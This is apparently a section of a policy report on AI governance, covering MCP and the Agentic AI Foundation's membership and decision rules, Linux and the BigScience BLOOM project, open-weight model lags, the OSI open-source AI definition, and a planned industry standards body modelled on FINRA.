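4. The server looks up Priya's calendar and returns the free times. If it needs permission or more information, it asks for that instead, and the app repeats the request with the user's answer attached.
5. The app passes the result to the model, which writes a reply.

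Without version numbers and other technical details, the request might look like this:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_free_time",
            "arguments": {"person": "Priya", "day": "Tuesday"}}}
```

The calendar company writes its server once, and any app that supports MCP can use it.

### Why rivals adopted it

MCP started as an internal project at Anthropic. OpenAI had begun supporting it by the spring of 2025, according to *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*, a post by the engineer Den Delimarsky on den.dev. By December, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all used it, and developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, as the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) reported at its launch.

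AI developers have joined largely because a shared format saves work. If five chatbots each need to connect to 1,000 tools, and every pair needs its own connector, developers have to write 5,000 connectors. With a shared format, they need only five clients and 1,000 servers, or 1,005 programs. OpenAI and Anthropic can also use tools that people built for each other's chatbots. A developer that refused to join would have to persuade toolmakers to do extra work just for its customers.

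Safety standards don't offer companies this kind of gain, since running an expensive test doesn't connect a chatbot to more applications. Anthropic also wrote the first version of MCP itself, which was much faster than working through an ISO committee, but speed alone wouldn't have persuaded its rivals to adopt the protocol.

By July 2026 MCP's main software kits had almost half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly, but growth this large probably reflects a real increase in use.

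### What the protocol leaves out

MCP covers the messages between an app and a tool, but not how a developer trains a model, which tests the model must pass or when the developer can release it. A model's request can be valid under MCP even if the model is misleading its user.

The protocol can support some safety features that customers want. The database company Supabase plans to have its server prompt users to confirm before an agent runs a query that would delete data. An optional extension lets an employer control its staff's connections centrally, for example by allowing only its engineers to use Claude with the project-management tool Asana.

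These features limit what an agent can do with a connected tool if the companies on both sides use them. They could prevent a good deal of ordinary damage, but they are not a test of whether the model itself is safe to release.

### Seats and dues

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025 with MCP and two other contributed projects. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for files that give coding agents instructions for working on a particular software project. More than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks already used the format. The payments company Block contributed goose, a program for building and running agents on a user's own computer.

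The Agentic AI Foundation has four membership tiers. The dues below are from its membership page and apply to organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Tier | Dues | Say on the governing board | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat each | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Gold | $200,000 | Nominations for an elected seat that Gold members share | Alibaba, Huawei, JPMorgan Chase |
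| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | No seat listed | Hugging Face, Uber |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | No vote | CERN, NIST, Center for Democracy & Technology |

Platinum membership is limited to eight places, and the founders took them all: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All eight are American. Because no Platinum places were left, Alibaba couldn't buy a guaranteed seat when it joined in August 2026.

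The foundation started with 49 members. Another 97 had joined by 24 February 2026, when David Nalley of AWS became chair of the board. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), he wrote that this was more than double what the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a successful older sister organisation, managed in its first six months. Membership reached 190 in May and 247 in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 305 members on 22 October.

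The foundation's growth hasn't spread power evenly among its members. Its announcements add up to about 50 Gold members by October. At $200,000 each, they would owe $10 million, compared with $2.8 million from the eight Platinum members. Each Platinum member has its own seat, while the Gold members share one elected representative. Zhong Wu of Shopify took that role in January. Digital rights groups and universities that join as Associates can take part in discussions but can't vote.

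The board's main powers are over strategy, the budget and which new projects the foundation accepts. A Technical Committee, with one person from each Platinum member, sets the entry requirements and reviews proposed projects. Anyone can watch its meetings. A post in the W3C mailing list thread *Agentic AI Foundation* (Cornejo, 2025) called the arrangement "a pay for access model".

The Agentic AI Foundation says members can lead working groups and propose new ones when they see a gap. The first seven groups cover subjects including security, identity and regulation. The groups send their ideas to the board and the Technical Committee, but neither of them writes MCP.

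### Who decides what goes into MCP

The protocol's maintainers decide technical questions under rules that Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced in July 2025, before the foundation existed. Anyone can propose a change, and a group of core maintainers meets every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. The two lead maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove the other core maintainers. The project compares their role to that of a "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a common arrangement in open-source software.

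Both lead maintainers work for Anthropic. David Soria Parra is one of MCP's two inventors. Delimarsky moved to Anthropic from Microsoft, and Model Context Protocol (2026) announced his promotion in April. The core group has eight people, including these two. Its other members include Paul Carleton of Anthropic, Clare Liguori of AWS and Nick Cooper of OpenAI. Anthropic therefore employs at least three of the eight, including everyone with a veto.

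According to the Model Context Protocol's governance page, maintainers serve as individuals and no company has a reserved seat. Delimarsky kept his place in the project when he changed employers, which fits this rule. But the rules also protect the lead maintainers. Only they can propose a change to the governance structure, which then needs support from two-thirds of the core maintainers and approval from the Linux Foundation. The lead maintainers' veto would also stand even if the other six voted unanimously against it.

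A Platinum member's $350,000 therefore doesn't buy a vote on the protocol. An engineer whose employer pays the foundation nothing could in principle become a core maintainer. But this takes a long record of useful work, which large companies can pay people to do full-time.

### How the login system changed

The rules for granting access to a tool show how outsiders can change MCP. An agent needs permission to read someone's work calendar, for example. MCP handles this with OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account on another service without sharing a password.

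In March 2025 MCP's designers published a version that in effect made every toolmaker run its own permission system. Aaron Parecki, director of identity standards at the login company Okta, objected on 3 April in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (Parecki, 2025). He argued that a separate service could issue the permissions, so the tool's server would only have to check them. PayPal, for instance, could keep using the system it already had for logging customers in.

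Delimarsky, then at Microsoft, opened a formal proposal four days later under his GitHub username, localden (2025). Two Microsoft divisions coordinated the work, and Soria Parra and others at Anthropic commented on it. The 18 June version of MCP included the change, 11 weeks after Parecki's post. Microsoft and Okta sell identity services, so they stood to gain from a rule that made those services easier to use with MCP. The rule also spared small toolmakers from writing security code that few of them understood.

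A second dispute concerned how an app identifies itself. Normally, a developer registers an app by hand with each service it uses. With 100 apps and the roughly 2,000 servers in MCP's registry at the time, that could require 200,000 registrations. MCP instead let apps register automatically, but some created a new registration every time a user logged in. The services accumulated thousands of records and had no clear way to tell which were safe to delete.

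In July 2025, Carleton and Parecki proposed in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* that an app identify itself with a web address its maker controls. The service the app connects to reads a short file at that address and decides whether to trust the app. They acknowledged that a malicious program on the user's computer could still impersonate a genuine app, and that adding another method might confuse developers. They also considered keeping the existing system or requiring registration by hand.

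Their method became the recommended one on 25 November. *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* (Parecki, 2025) noted that Microsoft's code editor had started supporting it before then. The July 2026 version of MCP began phasing out automatic registration.

Both changes relied on work at the IETF, where Parecki is also an editor for the OAuth group. The document behind the June change dated from 2016, and the IETF published it as a standard in April 2025. The one behind the November change was still a draft. A body with open participation thus influenced how frontier developers' products ask for access to other companies' services, even while its group on AI crawlers struggled to agree. It had this influence partly because a chatbot has to work with the login systems that banks and employers already run.

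None of this depended on membership of the Agentic AI Foundation, which didn't yet exist. Okta joined as a Gold member two weeks after the second change. Parecki's influence came from his expertise and his employer's interest in letting him use it.

### Decisions since the donation

The largest change to MCP under the foundation removed sessions, which let a server remember earlier requests from the same app. Sessions caused trouble for companies that spread requests over many computers, because each computer needed to know what the others had done. Core maintainer Peter Alexander proposed the change in March 2026 in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), and it took effect on 28 July.

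AWS, Google and Microsoft all welcomed the new version, as did much smaller companies that had faced the same problem. AWS also contributed an extension for long-running jobs. The companies that pay the highest dues clearly contribute a lot to the protocol, though Microsoft was already doing so before dues were introduced. Among the 97 organisations that joined in February, there is no obvious example yet of membership changing a decision about MCP.

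Nalley's best example of the foundation's value is MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool display charts and forms inside a chat. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, drawing on OpenAI's software and a community project, and Nalley credits the move to neutral governance with making their collaboration possible. It may have helped, but MCP Apps came out only seven weeks after the foundation's launch, and OpenAI was already using MCP, so the two companies might well have cooperated anyway.

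Anthropic, however, still maintained MCP's official software in April 2026, four months after giving the protocol away. That month, researchers at OX Security reported that the software could let attackers run commands on other people's computers, and they asked Anthropic to fix the problem in MCP itself. Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. One developer defended Anthropic in the article's comments, arguing that this part of MCP exists to start programs and that companies offering plugins should screen them.

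### How much control Anthropic gave up

The donation gives MCP's users some protection. A bank that builds 50 MCP servers, for example, wants to know that Anthropic won't change the terms to favour Claude. Anthropic can no longer change the project's governance without the Linux Foundation's approval, and the Linux Foundation's trademark policy covers the name. The project also promises at least 12 months' notice before it removes a feature. Swami Sivasubramanian of AWS said at the launch that a neutral home would let developers invest in MCP with confidence.

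Even so, Anthropic's design had become the standard before any of these protections existed, and Anthropic's employees still have the final say over it. A company whose design becomes the shared standard also has less to rewrite than its rivals. OpenAI has since followed a similar path, giving the foundation Open Responses in October 2026. Open Responses is a common format for apps to communicate with different companies' models, and it draws on OpenAI's own interface (EconoTimes, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives*, 2026).

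Some developers thought the donation came too early. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* quotes one who doubted that a protocol "barely a year old" was stable enough for a foundation. The maintainers removed sessions eight months later, which supports that worry but also suggests that the new arrangements didn't stop them from fixing a bad design.

The donation seems to have limited Anthropic's commercial control more than its technical control. MCP's open licence is a further check, since Google or OpenAI could copy the protocol and develop it separately if the lead maintainers abused their veto. But a split would bring back some of the duplicate work that MCP eliminated, so rivals would probably accept quite a few decisions they disliked before trying it. A better test of the foundation's neutrality would be a change that Anthropic opposed and most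 other core maintainers wanted. The new login rules and the removal of sessions weren't such a test, because Soria Parra supported both.

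## Open-source communities and the BLOOM language model

Open-source communities can build a rival product and give it away, an option that committees and forums lack. Linux, the core of the operating system on most servers and every Android phone, began as a student's project in 1991. Thirty years later, volunteers in a project called BigScience set out to build a large language model, BLOOM, in a similar spirit.

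### Who writes Linux and who can refuse a change

Linux 7.3 came out on 18 October 2026 with a record 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of whom were contributing for the first time (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*).

Most of the work on the Linux kernel comes from people whose employers pay them to do it. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) found that people with no employer wrote 3.9% of the changes in that version, released in February, and people whose employer was unknown wrote 9.8%. Consultants and employees of 227 known organisations wrote the other 86%, with Intel (11.1%) and Google (7.7%) contributing the most.

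Maintainers of each part of Linux review the changes these companies propose and can refuse them, and Linus Torvalds, who started the project, decides what goes into each release. The Linux Foundation, which also hosts the Model Context Protocol, pays Torvalds but doesn't choose the code. But companies can gain influence by employing maintainers. Meta's staff wrote only 2.6% of the changes in Linux 6.19 but gave 11.8% of maintainers' approvals of other people's work, more than any other employer's staff.

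A company that disagrees with the maintainers can "fork" Linux by copying the code and developing its own version. In 2010 the maintainers removed Google's Android drivers and objected to how Android kept phones from going to sleep. They could not block Android, because the licence allowed Google to carry on with its own version. But every new Linux release then meant extra work for Google, which gave it a reason to compromise, and in 2012 the two sides brought much of the code back together.

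Frontier models are now changing how the Linux community works. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, estimated that one-third to one-half of the 648 networking patches lined up for the next release looked like low-priority, AI-driven fixes and clean-ups. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote. His team was using several frontier models to help review patches. Version 7.4 also attracted a very large number of changes, although *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Torvalds thought AI might not be the only reason. Developers also expected 7.4 to receive long-term support.

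### How BigScience organised 1,200 people

BigScience grew out of talks between Hugging Face and the two French public bodies behind Jean Zay, a national supercomputer. One of them, GENCI, awarded the project free computing time, and work began in January 2021. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that EleutherAI was then the only non-corporate group outside China building large language models.

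More than 1,200 people registered for the project. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the project's own history, traces direct contributions to 365 of them, who lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. Most contributors were volunteers, and they included lawyers, linguists and philosophers as well as computer scientists.

The work began in 10 groups and grew to 30, covering subjects from data to engineering to ethics. Participants could start new groups and join several at once. Each group decided by consensus, which meant it had to address concerns from anyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise before it moved on. The chairs of all the groups held a call every two weeks. The organisers used a questionnaire to adopt the project's ethical charter because many members had no time for long discussions about values.

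Small groups of ordinary participants could add languages to BLOOM, and volunteers at ISO or the W3C have no comparable power. The organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages, then let any three people fluent in another language add it, provided they chose the sources and guided how the project processed them.

Consensus worked less well under a deadline. The team had the supercomputer only for a fixed period, so groups had to work at the same time on tasks that should have been done in order, such as setting rules for handling data and then searching for it. The project also hoped to set up a permanent international body to govern the data, but ran out of time.

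Hugging Face often stepped in when the volunteers couldn't agree or finish in time, and two of its employees managed the programme. Akiki and colleagues write that it is "far from certain" the project would have succeeded without the company's help. Several of them worked for Hugging Face, so they had some reason to stress its role, but the organisers also had good reason to present the project as a volunteer success. The BigScience community was broad, but it depended on one company for staff and one government for computing power.

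### What the community built

The team trained BLOOM on 384 Nvidia chips for about three and a half months in 2022. The model has 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Its 1.6 terabytes of training text cover 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

Some languages got onto the list with very little text. English makes up about 30% of the data, while the Niger-Congo languages of Africa, which include Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, together make up less than 0.03%. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, roughly the length of a short book.

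The table gives some of BLOOM's results. Translation scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the output matches a human translation.

| Task | BLOOM | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solving a programming problem at the first attempt | 15.5% | OpenAI's Codex, a specialist coding model: 28.8% |
| English to French | 45.0 | Meta's M2M, a specialist translation model: 42.0 |
| Hindi to English | 35.1 | M2M: 27.9 |
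| Swahili to Yoruba | 1.3 | M2M: 1.3 |

In HELM, an outside comparison of models on English tasks, BLOOM was roughly as accurate as the original GPT-3 from 2020. It was behind newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and behind OPT, a model of the same size from Meta. But in the BLOOM team's own tests, when each model was given one worked example first, BLOOM beat OPT on four of seven English tasks and matched it on the rest. By either set of results, a community with a public supercomputer had come within about two years of the leading company, while covering far more languages.

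Anyone could download BLOOM for free, but its licence had 13 restrictions on harmful uses. The software used to train it had an ordinary open-source licence without those restrictions.

### What became of BigScience

BigScience's organised project ended with a workshop in May 2022, and BLOOM came out in July. ChatGPT followed in November and quickly drew attention away from BLOOM. BigScience did not train a larger successor.

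The BLOOM project's methods lasted longer than the model. The project led to at least 16 other papers and to follow-up projects on programming languages (BigCode) and on libraries and archives (BigLAM). BigCode, which Hugging Face ran with the software company ServiceNow, released a 15-billion-parameter coding model called StarCoder in 2023 and let programmers remove their code from the training data. Unlike BigCode, frontier developers didn't publish their training data so that people could check it and opt out.

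The licence had a clearer effect on one company, Stability AI, which released its well-known image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022 under a licence that it openly adapted from BigScience's work. The restrictions were only a small burden on Stability AI, however, because they are very hard to enforce on a model that anyone can download.

The organisers advised anyone who wanted to try again to hire programme managers early and plan better for tasks that depend on one another. They were less sure whether to form a legal organisation, which could have raised money and paid people but would have taken too long to set up. Company employees might also have needed their managers' permission to join it. In a survey at the end, almost 70% of respondents said they would take part in a follow-up, though only 24 people answered.

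### Why a model is harder to fork

Programmers who fork Linux get everything they need to continue developing it. They can fix one fault at a time on ordinary computers and copy later improvements from the original.

Open-source developers who use an open-weight model get its finished parameters. These are easy to copy, and a small team can change the model's style or teach it a speciality with some extra training. But developers can't copy an improvement from a rival's next model line by line, because a new training run changes billions of parameters. To make a much better model, they usually need a new run, which takes data, expertise and a great deal of computing power. Even using a large model costs money. BigScience needed 16 specialised chips to run BLOOM as an online service.

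As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, so its final run took about 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion, or 3.9 × 10²³ operations. Developers rarely publish figures for newer models, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is nearly 1,300 times as many operations, and BLOOM's 384 chips would need about 370 years to do them.

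Communities and public institutions have kept training models since BLOOM, some of them on public supercomputers, as BigScience did. Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with its training code and data, which includes text in more than 1,000 languages.

Others spread the training over machines in different places. This is difficult because the chips in a training run normally exchange results constantly over very fast connections. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 by letting each site work alone for about 100 steps before sharing its results, so ordinary internet connections were enough. Thirty organisations and individuals supplied the machines. In March 2026 another project, Covenant-72B, reported a much larger run that anyone with suitable hardware could join.

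| Model | Source of computing power | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Relative to BLOOM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM (2022) | French public supercomputer | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1 |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 30 contributors | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.15 |
| Apertus (2025) | Swiss public supercomputer | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 16 |
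| Covenant-72B (2026) | Contributors over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1.2 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI's own data centre | Not public | Not public | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,300 |

The operation counts for the first four models come from the rule of thumb, so they are approximate. All four fall below 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

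Distributed training has therefore reached about the scale of BLOOM, nearly four years later. It may well improve, but it only solves the problem of connecting machines, which someone still has to own. Government supercomputers look more promising on these figures. Apertus used 16 times as much computing power as BLOOM, but to match Grok 4 a government would have to provide about 80 times as much as Apertus used, and it would probably want a say in the result. Neither Apertus nor INTELLECT-1 had open membership like BigScience's. The Swiss institutions and Prime Intellect made the main decisions themselves.

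### Defining open-source AI

Even if communities can't match the leading models, they might influence what companies share. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024, after about two years of consultation that included workshops on several continents. Volunteers also examined what developers had released for existing models, including BLOOM and Meta's Llama 2.

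The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires that anyone be able to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, without asking permission. The developer must publish the parameters, the training software and "all legally shareable data". It must also describe any data it can't share in enough detail for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system.

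That last rule caused the main dispute. OSI reasoned that privacy and copyright law prevent developers from publishing some data. A hospital couldn't release its patients' records, for instance, so a rule that all data must be public would exclude most medical models. Critics replied that people can't properly study or rebuild a system without its training data. *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, a post on OSI's discussion forum, cited the AI developer Luca Antiga's warning that the definition raised legal concerns for businesses. Others objected to having a single threshold. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*, Peter Zaitsev, the founder of the database company Percona, said that OSI should have described a "spectrum" of openness.

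BLOOM's team could legally distribute only 223 of its 498 datasets, so a stricter rule on data would have excluded even a project whose main purpose was openness. BLOOM also fails the definition OSI adopted, because its licence forbids some uses. OSI thought the model would probably qualify with different legal terms.

Most models from Meta, Mistral and Stability AI also fell short of OSI's definition of open source AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Meta's Llama licence required companies with more than 700 million users to get special permission, and Meta didn't release the training data. Meta spokesperson Faith Eischen said the company agreed with OSI on many things but not on the definition, and that there was "no single open source AI definition" (quoted in OODA Loop's *Open source AI must reveal its training data per new OSI definition*). Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition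 of open source AI* (2024) reported that Meta objected to the requirement to give details of training data.

Meta kept the 700-million-user limit when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Some other developers chose freer licences after OSI's definition came out. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025, and OpenAI used the Apache 2.0 licence for its gpt-oss models that August. Both licences allow almost any use, but neither company published its training data, so these models don't meet the definition either. The companies didn't credit OSI, and both had commercial reasons to make their models easy to adopt.

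OSI can't fine a company for using the term "open source" loosely, and Meta lost little by ignoring OSI. OSI's head, Stefano Maffulli, told Kroet that he feared a handful of companies would be "the only ones who have the edge". A definition can make a company's claims easier to check, but it doesn't provide the chips or data needed to compete.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

The strongest open-weight models now come from companies, and most of the leading ones are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The lag for each model runs from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same benchmark score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

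| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta, US | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek, China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot AI, China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Moonshot AI, China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | Amazon, US | 175 |

By 3 December the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of them, had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Other measures give somewhat different results. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai leads the open models. All of these may understate the gap, since companies often have stronger models they haven't released.

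Cheap models this close to the frontier put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged in August that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. It noted that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice the volume OpenAI had handled for outside software at the end of March, although the comparison favors Fireworks because its figure is five months later. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper alternative. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) describes a milder possibility, in which businesses use open models for custom work alongside stronger closed ones.

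Competition of this kind has probably changed at least one release decision. Less than two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a new strategy. About six months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The timing and Altman's remark both suggest that competition was a cause, and they are stronger evidence than any that BLOOM or the OSI definition affected a frontier developer.

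But DeepSeek and Moonshot are companies, and their users don't govern them. A programmer in Kenya can download Kimi, change it and build a business on it, but has no vote on which languages Moonshot adds next, which safety tests it runs or whether it publishes its next model. In BigScience, that programmer and two friends could have added a language. If Moonshot stopped releasing weights, its users would keep the last version and fall further behind with every new frontier model.

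Open-weight releases also limit what other bodies can achieve. The US government was able to take Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days because Anthropic controlled every copy, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, a hacking ability that a frontier developer restricts in June could be available to download by about January. A standard for holding back dangerous models would give people some time to repair their software if it covered only developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. To do more, it would also have to bind Moonshot and Z.ai before they publish their models.

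## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body for frontier AI, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would start with these three American companies, whereas ISO and IEC's AI committee has 45 participating countries.

### How the plan emerged

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). He wanted to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, and expected the industry to pay for most of it.

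According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were in talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later.

At first the companies wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly questioned new rules. This account comes from *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves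 before it did anything more.

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead with the standards body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. No launch had become public by early December.

The government may still have a role. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and calls for internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation as part of this work. His permission would give SAFA political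 support, but it wouldn't by itself oblige anyone to join or obey.

### What the authority would do

The reported plan gives SAFA four main tasks:

- Support outside testing of models before their release.
- Write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices.
- Set qualifications for independent auditors and certify them.

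The companies haven't decided whether SAFA would also run tests. A small centre in the US Commerce Department, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), already tests some models, but some members of the working group doubt that the centre has the resources to keep up.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also haven't settled who can join SAFA or what happens to a company that breaks the rules. SAFA would decide which models count as "frontier". The working group doesn't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, though they could be added later if their models became capable enough.

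People under consideration for senior posts include Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The companies hadn't contacted some of the candidates when the news broke. Independence is a harder question for the possible scientific advisers, Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Barnes runs METR, which evaluates frontier models and might one day want SAFA's certificate. Both know the subject unusually well, but each would need to stay out of some decisions.

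### How FINRA makes brokers comply

FINRA is a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it. FINRA writes rules, inspects members and can demand their records. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules. In 2021, for example, it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million, partly because the app had given them misleading information.

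The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public regulator, supervises FINRA. The SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment and can reject them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Undecided, with no law requiring it |
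| Access to records | Can punish members who refuse | No announced power |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Public oversight | The SEC reviews rules and penalties | None planned |
| Board | Public members must outnumber industry members | No published rules |
| Funding | Mostly the industry | Mostly the industry, in Hassabis's proposal |

Compulsory membership makes the penalties effective. Suppose, as before, that a safety test costs a company 3 and is worth 2 to every company in the industry. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all run it, each gains 6 and spends 3, so each is better off by 3 than if none of them ran it. But if one stops, it still gains 4 from the other two companies' tests and spends nothing, which leaves it better off by 1 than if it had kept testing.

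A fine of more than 1 would remove that temptation, as long as the company couldn't avoid the fine by resigning. A broker that leaves FINRA generally has to stop selling securities to the public, but a developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models. Its reputation would suffer somewhat, and customers and insurers might ask awkward questions. A company that never joined, such as Meta, would gain 6 from the members' tests and spend nothing.

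Congress could make membership compulsory, but it would probably have to add public oversight. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision. Expulsion would probably have put Alpine out of business, and the court doubted that the government could leave such a decision to a private organisation. The same objection would apply to a private AI authority with the power to shut a developer out of the market.

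### The Frontier Model Forum

The three companies already belong to a similar organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum is a non-profit that identifies good safety practices, supports research and standards, and helps companies share information with governments and outside researchers. It has published guidance on testing models for dangerous capabilities, and its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* covers one of the subjects SAFA would take on.

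The Forum's work depends on its members' cooperation. It noted in one report that every member had published a framework for managing frontier risks, which shows that the companies share an approach. But Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions in 2023, so the Forum may have refined the frameworks rather than prompted them.

SAFA would be more useful than the Forum if it could certify auditors and get companies to accept their findings. Otherwise, it might mostly repeat the Forum's work. A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

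### How a few companies' text could become an international standard

The Forum also supports a public route to standards. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States at ISO, announced a project called INCITS 594202x. INCITS, the American committee for information technology standards, is writing it. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the project as a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced general-purpose models, including cyber and biological threats.

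The project is open to people from industry, government, universities and civil society. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed it and was due to chair a discussion of the subject in July with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. Microsoft also sits on INCITS's AI committee, so the Forum's members can propose their own practices as a starting point.

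ANSI announced no plan to take the project to ISO, but INCITS's AI committee already prepares the American position for ISO and IEC's AI committee, SC 42. A text could therefore pass through several groups:

| Step | Who could change the text |
| --- | --- |
| Companies suggest practices | The Forum's members and staff |
| INCITS writes an American standard | Committee members, and members of the public who comment |
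| The United States proposes it to SC 42 | Participating countries, which decide whether to start a project |
| SC 42 writes an international version | Experts from national bodies and partner organisations |
| Countries comment and vote | National bodies, including some outside SC 42 |
| Governments use the standard | Lawmakers and regulators, who can add requirements or ignore it |

For example, a clause might let each developer set its own threshold for a dangerous hacking ability. A university researcher on the American committee could propose a common threshold. If the companies defeated that proposal, Japan or Germany could raise it again at SC 42, and the EU could still reject the finished standard as too weak for its own law.

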